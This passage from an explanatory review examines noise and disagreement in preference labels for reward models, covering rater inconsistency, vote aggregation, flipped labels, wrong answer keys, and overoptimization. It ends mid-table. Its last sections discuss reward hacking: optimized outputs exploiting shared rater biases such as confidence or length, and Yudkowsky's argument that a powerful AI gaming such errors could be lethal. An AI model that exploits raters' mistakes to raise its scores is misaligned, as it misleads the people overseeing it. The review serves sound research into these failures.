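Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers showed which pairs raters disagreed on. Given one strongly contested pair and one agreed pair, both drawn at random, a good reward model should usually give the contested pair the smaller gap. The standard reward models, including two large public ones, identified the contested pair 40% to 49% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Models that predicted a spread of scores for each answer, to represent different raters' views, did better. The best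 of these identified the contested pair 58% to 65% of the time, and predicted which answer people preferred about as accurately as the standard models.

One AI rater declared a winner about as often when people disagreed (74% of MultiPref pairs) as when they agreed (73%). In MultiPref pairs where people disagreed and only one answer complied with the request, the rater preferred the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A developer who evaluates models with such a rater would give a lower score to a model that refuses whenever some users think it should.

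### Why a flagged label is not a proven error

Software can look for doubtful labels in datasets that have only one rating per item. Cleanlab, an open-source tool, uses a classifier's predictions for data that the classifier was not trained on, and flags items whose recorded label conflicts with a confident prediction. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used it to estimate the noise in five datasets:

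| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

A flag means that a classifier disagreed with a label, and the classifier may be wrong, so the table doesn't show that raters got 39% of HH wrong. The classifier will also tend to flag honest minority opinions, because it learns what most labels look like. Pan and colleagues say only that flagged samples "potentially" contain noise.

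The highest estimates may also reflect how Pan and colleagues prepared the data. They study reward models that judge one answer at a time, so each answer needs its own label. For datasets with scores, they labelled an answer good if its score was above the median and bad otherwise. HH and SHP contain comparisons instead, and Pan and colleagues do not explain how they converted them. HH's training set has 160,800 pairs, exactly half the number of samples in the table, which suggests that they labelled each chosen answer "good" and each rejected answer "bad". If so, when a rater correctly picked the better of two excellent answers, the other would be labelled "bad", and Cleanlab might flag that label even though the rater made no mistake.

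A low estimate doesn't prove that the labels are right either. If most raters favour summaries that copy the source text, the classifier will learn this preference and flag the few raters who don't share it. An AI rater's labels may also be easy to predict because it repeats the same mistakes.

### People who disagree with themselves

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people give answers, called non-attitudes, to questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. People may give a non-attitude to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and surveys that offer "I don't know" as an option get quite different results. Rating forms that require a choice don't offer that option.

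In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for the same problem in two datasets of human ratings. In PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings that the same person gave to very similar items, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistent ratings in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). However, a robustness check in the same paper, at the same similarity threshold, gives an inconsistency rate of 55% across 43,933 PRISM pairs. The paper doesn't explain why the two figures differ, so the true rate in PRISM is unclear.

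In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types:

| Type of response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | 25 | One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
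| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads or misunderstands the task | 4 | An answer that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person got 63 and 85 |

These proportions are weak evidence about ratings in general. The sample is small and includes only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, so it can't show how many ratings are non-attitudes. The sorting also depended heavily on the subject of the conversation. Ghafouri and colleagues classed a case as a non-attitude when they could not imagine a preference that would explain the scores. They put all 18 cases of small talk, such as greetings and thanks, in this category, but any inconsistent rating of small talk would have gone there. Some of the differences may have had ordinary reasons. PRISM users often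 scored several models' answers side by side, so they might have given a plain greeting a lower score when it appeared next to a warmer one.

The paper argues that non-attitudes matter most for judgements about values, but these cases don't directly support this. Only four of the 44 cases concerned ethics or politics, and none of those was a non-attitude. Three of those four were constructed preferences, which carry some information about what the rater cares about.

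PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words:

| Request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
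| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

For the app, many raters changed their scores greatly, but the average hardly moved because the changes mostly cancelled out, as random errors would. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, so adding more raters would not remove the effect of the wording. The version that seemed more harmful used the phrase "ignoring alarms", while the other referred to suppressing automatic shutdown, and one rater scored them 100 and 0.

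In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. About 8% of the ratings went the wrong way by more than 15 points. But one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and a rater could reasonably disagree. A rater might think, for instance, that a question about gaining the trust of teenagers online is as dangerous as one about younger children.

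### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that in PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Raters' inconsistency had a strong negative correlation (−0.65) with their average harm rating. If inconsistency were only random noise, the two halves should have given similar average scores.

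But this analysis measured inconsistency differently from the repeated and reworded items. It divided the variation in a person's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm, by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A reliable rater can also vary a lot within a theme. Suppose one person rates five self-harm prompts at 90, 95, 90, 95 and 90, while another rates them at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 90. The second person is more lenient and will probably count as more inconsistent, but may simply have noticed that some prompts ask for help and others for methods. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to contain prompts at many levels of harm, so careful raters should vary their scores. Inconsistency and leniency are linked in these data, but unstable opinions may not be the cause.

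Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation in their appendix, panels of five raters decided whether a prompt was harmful, with scores above 50 counting as votes for harm. Panels from the steadier half of raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the less steady half did so on 11. By this count, removing the less steady raters changed 11.3% of verdicts. Only adding the 11 prompts to the 17 gives a result close to the published figure, at 18.7%. The paper does not explain the difference between 11.3% and 18.6%.

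Even the lower figure needs to be compared with chance. When half of all raters consider a prompt harmful, two random panels of five will reach opposite verdicts half the time, and PluriHarms deliberately contains many borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many verdicts would change if the raters were split at random. They also did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, so nobody knows whether the filter would improve a model or merely make it stricter.

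People's background, politics and psychological traits barely predicted how inconsistent they were, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

### Disagreement as a difference in values

Li and colleagues take almost the opposite view of the disagreements in PluriHarms. They think many borderline prompts have no single correct harm rating, and that averaging the ratings hides the views of people with different values. For example, raters who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher harm ratings, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones. Safety models also predicted ratings better when adapted to individual raters.

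Li and colleagues found that raters' traits, including their answers to questionnaires about values and morality, explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings. Including combinations of traits raised this to 6.9%. Much of the total variation comes from differences between the prompts, so the traits explain more of the disagreement between raters than these percentages suggest. Still, a large part of the disagreement remains unexplained and could come from slips, passing moods or values that the questionnaires missed.

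Disagreement can also arise when people would accept either answer but have to choose one. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts about local life. For each prompt, three people marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers had majority approval. The paper gives the date of Malaysia's independence as an example of a question with two valid answers. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also took in Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963.

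The 79% is weaker evidence of different values than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Their written reasons are better evidence, since some cited local customs or practical circumstances. The experiment does show that people often approve of several answers to the same prompt, which they couldn't record on a form that allows only one choice.

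The repeat test that Liu and colleagues proposed for catching careless raters could also distinguish real differences in values from a lack of opinion. Suppose raters split evenly between two answers. If nearly all of them make the same choice a week later, they probably form two groups with different preferences, but if half of them switch, few had a firm preference. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters are rarely asked the same question twice in the most widely used datasets. Repetition also wouldn't reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, since both would answer consistently. A developer who mistook this difference in interpretation for a difference in values might build two reward models when a clearer question would have been enough.

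### How one reward model blends groups of raters

Standard training combines everyone's labels in one reward model, which does not know who gave each label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what such a model learns. One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The table adds made-up numbers to this example, for eight richer raters and two poorer ones:

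| Answer | Value to each richer rater | Value to each poorer rater | Average share of comparisons won | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 6 | 6 | 90% | 6 |
| Interview tips | 5 | 5 | 40% | 5 |
| Pell Grant information | 4 | 30 | 20% | 9.2 |

All ten raters prefer the essay tips to the interview tips, and eight prefer them to the grant information. The essay tips therefore win 100% of the votes in one comparison and 80% in the other, an average of 90%. This average is called the Borda count, after a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

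In the example, the reward model ranks the grant information last, even though it has the highest average value. Reinforcement learning would then push the chatbot towards essay tips. Compared with a chatbot that explained the grant, each richer student would gain 2 points and each poorer student would lose 24. More ratings from the same population would not change this, because the poorer students would make the same choices if the grant information were worth only 7 to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only such anonymous comparisons can always recover the order of the average values.

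The minority would lose less if the prompt revealed the relevant difference. When a student writes that their family can't afford tuition, the reward model can learn that grant information is valuable then. The problem arises when two students type the same question but need different answers. Ranking answers by average value is also risky, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge, because a few people with extreme preferences could outweigh everyone else.

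The Borda count can also overrule a majority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that it can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Suppose six raters rank three answers A, B, C, and four rank them B, C, A. A beats both rivals by six votes to four, so its Borda count is 60%. B loses to A but beats C unanimously, so its count is 70% and it wins. Without C, A would have won, so the result depends partly on which other answers the developer happened to generate.

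This gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the six supporters of A claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and A would win. Probably few paid raters do this, since they rarely know how others will vote, but an organized group could.

Random slips do much less damage to the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the Borda order matches the order of average values if the differences between raters follow the same random pattern for every answer. This assumption is reasonable for slips that are equally likely on any answer, but not for two groups who want different things.

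Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a case in which the cause of the disagreement was known. Anthropic collected about half of HH by asking raters which answer was more helpful, and the other half by asking which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then used them to score pairs of safe and harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The reward model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the one trained on harmlessness and 25% for the combined model. The combined model had learned a compromise between the two sets of instructions because its training data didn't show which set each rater had followed.

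## What do random labelling errors do to a trained model?

Suppose that a share p of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and that each rater records the wrong choice with probability e. Some labels for A then come from raters who prefer A and record it correctly. The rest come from raters who prefer B and slip:

recorded share for A = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

If 20% of labels are flipped at random (e = 0.2), an answer A that raters truly prefer 90% of the time is preferred in 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74% of the labels. A remains the majority choice, as it would at any error rate below 50%, but its lead over an even split falls from 40 points to 24, because random flips multiply every lead by 1 − 2e.

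It takes more labels to detect a smaller lead. The share of n labels that favour A varies by chance by about 0.5/√n. If the lead shrinks to 60% of its former size, the chance variation must shrink to 60% as well, which takes 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many labels. In general, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)²:

| Noise rate | A 90% preference appears as | Bradley-Terry gap | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
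|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 |
| 45% | 54% | 0.16 | 100 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

The last column is accurate for close calls. It is too low for lopsided preferences, but those need few labels anyway.

Raters may make more errors when the better answer is on one side than on the other. Suppose they miss the better answer 30% of the time when it is on the right and 10% of the time when it is on the left. If the better answer appears equally often on each side, the effect is the same as a 20% error rate on both sides. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves this equivalence for any model whose preference reverses when the two answers swap places, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

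Noise also shrinks the gaps between scores. With 20% noise, a unanimous preference appears as 80%, so the gap between two answers can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. An answer that everyone rejects because it recommends a lethal dose would then lose by 1.39, only slightly more than the 1.05 for an answer that 90% of raters reject because it's dull.

Smaller gaps weaken the training that follows. At the ideal end point that Rafailov and colleagues derived, with a penalty of β = 1, a model that started out equally likely to write A or B would write A 74% of the time instead of 90%. Halving β would raise this to 89%. But no single value of β can restore the gap for every pair, because noise shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones.

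The derivation assumes one noise rate for the whole dataset. Pan and colleagues argue that real noise varies, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Suppose that 90% of raters prefer the better answer to each question, but that they accidentally pick the answer they don't prefer 5% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on hard ones. The gap would be 1.8 on easy questions but only 0.3 on hard ones. The better answer would still score higher on every question, but the tuned model would be rewarded much less for improving on the hard ones.

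### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the effect on reward models by flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's HH dataset. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were flipped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were flipped for one with 2 billion. The formula predicts halving at 25% when gaps are small, which is between the two measured rates.

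With 10% of labels flipped, the reward model's accuracy, meaning the share of pairs it ordered correctly, fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The derivation leads us to expect a small drop, since accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher and not on the size of the gap between the scores. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of signal.

The rankings do suffer at higher noise rates. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. It was 84.3% with the original labels, 75.7% when random labels replaced half of them, and 53.2% when random labels replaced them all. In a two-way choice, a random label is right half the time, so replacing half the labels is closer to a noise rate of 25% than 50%. (The correspondence is rough here, because the labels were on a scale with several levels.)

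Wu also found that label noise made reward models' scores depend more on answer length. The correlation between the two was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them flipped. Labels flipped at that rate contain no information about what raters want, so the preference for length must come from the model or the training procedure. Random labelling errors may therefore lead a reward model to make systematic errors.

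### Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiment

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) at Google ran the first systematic test of how random noise in preference labels affects a tuned language model, reported in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They needed to know the right label for every pair of outputs, so they treated the preferences of reward models with 11 billion parameters as correct. They trained two of these reward models on human preferences, one for summarizing Reddit posts and one for giving helpful replies in dialogue.

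Gao and colleagues tuned a much smaller model, with 770 million parameters. It generated eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with the gold reward model, corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, and trained the small model on the result with DPO. They measured success by the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the gold reward model scored the tuned model's answer above the original model's. They repeated each experiment five to ten times.

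The experiments used three types of noise. Random noise gave every label the same chance of being flipped. Stochastic noise made mistakes more likely when two answers had similar gold scores, as when a person is unsure which answer is better. Gaussian noise added a random amount to each answer's gold score before the scores were compared, to imitate an imperfect reward model.

The damage grew faster as the noise increased. Below a noise rate of 30%, each extra 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Gao and colleagues estimate that commonly used preference data has a noise rate of roughly 20% to 40%, so some developers may be working close to the range where the win rate drops steeply.

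Training still helped at a noise rate of 45%, with a win rate above 50%. At 50%, where the labels were random, it made the model slightly worse. The size of the dataset may explain why labels with 45% noise were still useful. The summarization set had 93,000 training entries, and four pairs for each would make 372,000 labels. By the formula above, these would carry about as much information at 45% noise as 3,700 clean labels.

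Gao and colleagues first tried to limit the damage with regularization, which restrains how closely a model fits its training data. They tested a stronger KL penalty and, separately, more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The stronger penalty generally did not help and sometimes hurt, while more dropout did significant harm. The derivation suggests one reason the penalty failed: noise already shrinks the gaps between scores, and a stronger penalty further weakens the effect of those gaps.

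Gao and colleagues got better results by filtering the data, keeping only pairs for which the gold reward model's confidence in the winner met a threshold. A threshold of 80% removed over half the pairs but consistently improved results with stochastic and Gaussian noise, where most of the errors were among the discarded close calls. It did not help with purely random flips, since these are just as common among clear choices. A threshold of 99% removed too much data and made results worse.

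This is a best case for filtering, because a developer who had the gold reward model would not need the noisy labels. In practice, the confidence estimates would have to come from a model that might make the same mistakes as the raters.

The three types of noise did similar harm at the same rate, and Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate mattered rather than the type. But none of the three favours a particular feature, such as length or a confident tone. Even the Gaussian noise is drawn separately for each answer, whereas an imperfect reward model might overrate every long answer. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion only for errors that don't consistently favour one kind of answer.

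The effect of labelling errors can depend heavily on which pairs they fall on. Wu flipped 30% of the labels used to train reward models, choosing either the pairs with the smallest gaps between answers or those with the largest. Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the clear ones left it largely intact. Gao and colleagues' stochastic noise also fell mostly on close pairs, but its effect was mild because the labels for those pairs still favoured the better answer slightly more often than not. Wu flipped every label among the chosen pairs, so they consistently favoured the worse answer.

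### A theory of learning from noisy preferences

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) gave conditions under which a model can provably learn the right preferences despite flipped labels. Their result covers DPO and several related methods, and relies on simplifying assumptions.

A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, before it chooses the next word. Im and Li assume that these embeddings form two clusters, and that the right answer is one word for every prompt in the first cluster and another word for every prompt in the second. They also assume that each label flips independently with the same probability. Training stops after a limited number of steps, as it usually does in practice, rather than continuing until the model fits every label.

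If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the theorem sets a limit of slightly below 50% on the noise rate. Below that limit, the trained model will very probably get almost all new prompts right, and the bound on its errors is the same at every noise rate. The gap between the limit and 50% shrinks as the dataset grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√N for N labels. Going from 1,000 labels to 100,000 cuts the gap to about an eighth of its size.

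When the clusters are loose or close together, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2e)², the same factor as in the simple derivation. As noise approaches 50%, the error rate rises roughly linearly towards 50%. Im and Li also expect the theorem to hold when each label has its own noise rate, with e replaced by the average rate. This would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that their three types of noise were similarly harmful.

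Im and Li tested these predictions on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using sets of questions about an AI's attitudes. In a set about willingness to make "acausal trades", meaning deals between agents who cannot communicate, the embeddings for the two answers were far apart, and accuracy held up as noise increased. In a set about the desire to remove safety precautions, the two clusters of embeddings were closer together, and accuracy began to decline steadily at lower noise rates. A smaller Llama model separated the answers less well in both sets and was less robust to noise, while a version already tuned to follow instructions did better.

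The assumptions fit these tests better than they fit ordinary preference data, because an attitude question has only two possible short answers, while two essays can differ in accuracy, length, tone and much else. The theory also covers only training on a fixed set of pairs, not reinforcement learning.

### Wrong answers in checkable tasks

A program that checks answers avoids human lapses of attention, but its answer key may still be wrong. In 2025 two groups reported that reinforcement learning could work nearly as well with wrong rewards as with correct ones. Shao and colleagues trained a model using maths answers they believed were all incorrect, and its score came within five points of the score from training on correct answers. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths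 problems. It reached 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

Zhu and Kang disputed these claims in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (March 2026). They checked 20 of the "incorrect" answers in Shao and colleagues' dataset and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognize the right answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 models and manual checks to remove 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with answers that were actually wrong.

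They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model that Shao and colleagues had also used. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than when trained with correct answers, depending on the benchmark, and no higher than when rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. This suggests that at least part of the earlier improvement came from learning the answer format, which a model can learn just as well from an incorrect answer key.

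Smaller amounts of noise did less damage. The average drop was 1.5 points with 10% of answers wrong and 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Zhu and Kang also tested five algorithms meant to stabilise training or correct for noise, using data with half the answers wrong. All five did 3.1 to 7.3 points worse than ordinary training on clean data.

The same problem appeared with human mistakes. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372. Five models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than the same models trained on the originals. This is more direct evidence about poor human data than the maths experiment, although it concerns answer keys rather than preferences.

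Despite their dispute, the two groups measured similar losses at moderate noise rates. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 with 40% of rewards reversed, and Zhu and Kang's lost a little over 3 points with half the answers wrong. This comparison is rough because the models and algorithms differed. Zhu and Kang object that Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random, whereas a real checking program applies fixed rules. Their own experiment does not show that Lv and colleagues' measurement was wrong.

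Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, try to reconcile such results. They argue that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, and that random errors mostly slow learning down. A checker can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. The useful signal shrinks by this factor:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

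If both shares equal e, J is 1 − 2e, the same factor as for flipped preferences. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning learns more slowly as J falls, learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. The kind of error also makes some difference. In programming experiments with J at 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongly rejected answers and 14.6 when most were wrongly accepted ones, compared with 20.8 without noise.

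Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. When Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of rewards, training collapsed for Llama-3.1-8B, although J was still 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested a harsher kind of noise, replacing the right answer with the wrong answer that the model gave most often. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the training answers were wrong, but Llama models did worse on new problems despite earning high rewards in training. An automatic checker decided which answers were wrong, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been right.

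The results for Qwen may not apply to other models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from training with completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. When given the first 60% of the text of a MATH-500 problem, it can also complete the rest word for word for over half of the problems, which suggests that it had seen them before. Training might therefore bring out answers or habits that the model already has, almost regardless of the reward. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

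### Why wrong answer keys and wrong preferences may act differently

Suppose the answer to a maths problem is 12, but the answer key gives 14 because its writer made a common mistake. The model tries the problem 16 times and answers 12 ten times, 14 four times and something else twice. GRPO, the algorithm that Zhu and Kang used, compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. Only the four attempts that answered 14 earn the reward, so training makes 14 more likely and 12 less likely. This happens each time the problem comes up. If the checker instead made independent mistakes on 20% of attempts, 12 would earn the reward 80% of the time and each wrong answer would earn it 20% of the time, so training would still favour 12.

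Zhu and Kang call the result a "confirmation bias loop". The wrong answers in their maths dataset came from the model's own mistakes, so the model could easily produce them again. Its average reward during training was 149% higher with these wrong answers than with correct ones, and its outputs lost variety faster.

A wrong answer key that the model never matches should do less harm than one it sometimes matches, because every attempt scores zero and none is reinforced over another. Yet when Zhu and Kang used random numbers as answers, accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below that of the untrained model. One possible reason is that GRPO, the training algorithm, divides each reward's distance from the average by the rewards' standard deviation. A single chance match among 16 attempts therefore counts almost four times as much as one correct attempt in a group where half are correct.

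A wrong label on a preference pair is always the reverse of the right one, but a wrong answer key for a maths problem could be any of countless wrong answers. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that this makes answer keys a poor fit for methods that estimate how often one label turns into another. But a wrong key can be less harmful than a reversed reward, because it rewards one wrong answer instead of all of them. This may be why training with half the keys wrong still worked fairly well, while Lv and colleagues' model learned nothing with half the rewards reversed.

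Random errors in preference labels can also cancel out across similar pairs. With checkable rewards, each problem has its own answer key, and correct keys for other problems don't correct a wrong one. But a wrong key directly affects only one problem, while a reward model's mistakes can affect every answer it scores.

### Do noisy labels hasten overoptimization?

Random labelling errors might cause overoptimization when the dataset is limited, because they make the reward model's scores less accurate. The more answers a developer generates and scores, the more likely the top one ranks first because of an error in its score. With unlimited labels, randomly flipping fewer than half of them would not change which answers score highest, so it should not cause overoptimization.

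Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found this effect while building a cheap substitute for human raters. When they trained models on crowdworkers' preferences, win rates rose and then fell as the models became overoptimized. When they replaced the crowdworkers with GPT-4 and a single fixed prompt, win rates no longer fell. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of raters about as often as another person did, but its labels were much more consistent than people's. To imitate people better, they used 13 differently prompted AI raters and flipped 25% of the labels, and win rates again rose and then fell.

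They then tested the factors separately using best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimization. Without flipped labels, the win rate kept rising as n increased, whether the labels came from one AI rater or 13. Flipped labels produced most of the fall in win rate. This effect appeared at noise rates of 25% and 35% but not at 17.5%, and it generally grew with the noise rate.

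Noise at this level probably did more than make selection less efficient. If a reward model's errors followed a bell curve and were unrelated to quality, picking from more answers would still improve average quality, only more slowly. A falling win rate means that the highest-scoring answers tend to share a fault. Wu found that reward models depend more on length when labels are noisy, which suggests one such fault, but Dubois and colleagues did not show that length caused the fall.

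The dataset had 10,000 labelled pairs, one per instruction. By the formula, 25% noise makes them equivalent to about 2,500 clean labels. Noise may therefore hasten overoptimization partly by making the dataset effectively smaller, in which case more labels should help. The simulation also exaggerated the problem somewhat. A single simulated rating differed from the majority 43% of the time, compared with 35% for a human rating.

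Later work shows that overoptimization can also occur without noisy labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller reward models on its labels, with and without 25% noise. Single reward models led to overoptimization in both cases. It may have occurred even with clean labels because they increased n to 12,500, compared with 1,024 in AlpacaFarm, and most of their reward models were very small.

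Wrong labels made overoptimization harder to prevent in an experiment by Coste and colleagues, who trained five reward models on the same data and averaged their scores. In best-of-n sampling, averaging stopped overoptimization when the labels were clean but not when 25% were wrong. Using the lowest of the five scores worked in both cases, as did subtracting a penalty when the five scores differed. One model that greatly overrates an answer can make the average too high, but the lowest score is too high only if all five models overrate the answer.

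In Wu's best-of-n test, a model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and Wu used the corrupted reward models to choose among them. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the choices. The more labels had been flipped, the less the choices improved, and with half the labels flipped they were no better than random picks. But every corrupted reward model gave higher scores as the number of answers increased, so a developer with no gold standard would have seen what looked like steady progress.

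A strong KL penalty can prevent overoptimization in reinforcement learning. With noisy labels and a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization in PPO, and this noticeably reduced the quality of the final model. When they combined five reward models in either of the two more cautious ways, a penalty of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce quality.

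## What happens when raters make the same mistakes?

More labels cancel out random errors, but not the mistakes that raters share. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew an alarming conclusion from this in "AGI Ruin" (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence would kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has since reissued the list. Point 20 of MIRI's *agi ruin* describes raters' mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The argument has four steps:

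1. Raters make mistakes that follow a pattern.
2. The best predictor of their ratings must therefore predict the mistakes as well.
3. An AI that gets the highest possible ratings will do so partly by triggering the mistakes.
4. If that AI is powerful enough, people die.

The original wording of point 20 is terse. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a forum dialogue about the point, opens with a careful reader who does not understand it.

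A reward model that predicts raters' choices well also learns the mistakes they share. If raters like confident answers, for example, a model that didn't account for this would mispredict some of their choices. The harm depends on what raters wrongly like and how hard the developer optimizes for it.

### Picking the best of 16 answers

Suppose all raters favour confident answers, so that each rating is the sum of an answer's quality and how confident it sounds. Quality and confidence are unrelated and follow bell curves with the same spread, so both can be measured in standard deviations. A developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest rating.

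On average, the highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Ratings have two equally variable parts, so their standard deviation is √2, or 1.41, and the winning rating is 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.50 above average. Quality and confidence play the same role in the sum, so each contributes half:

gain in quality = gain in confidence = 2.50 / 2 = 1.25

If the ratings had measured only quality, the winning answer would have gained 1.77 in quality. The raters' shared liking for confident answers reduces the possible improvement by about 30% and makes the chosen answers much more confident for no good reason.

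Adding raters does not correct a bias toward confident answers that they all share. Suppose that each rating also contains a random error that varies as much as quality does. With one rater per answer, choosing the top-rated answer raises quality and confidence by 1.02 each. Both gains rise to 1.22 with the average of ten raters and to 1.25 with unlimited raters. Averaging reduces the random errors, which improves the developer's ability to pick good answers and confident ones equally.

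A confident tone can lower an answer's true value, for instance by persuading a patient to take the wrong dose. The table shows the results when it does, whereas so far we have assumed that it has no effect. "Quality" now means everything about the answer except its tone, and all figures are relative to picking an answer at random.

| Answers to choose from | Gain in quality, and in confidence | True value if a point of confidence costs half a point | True value if it costs two points | True value if only extreme tones cost much |
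|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.36 | −0.73 | 0.62 |
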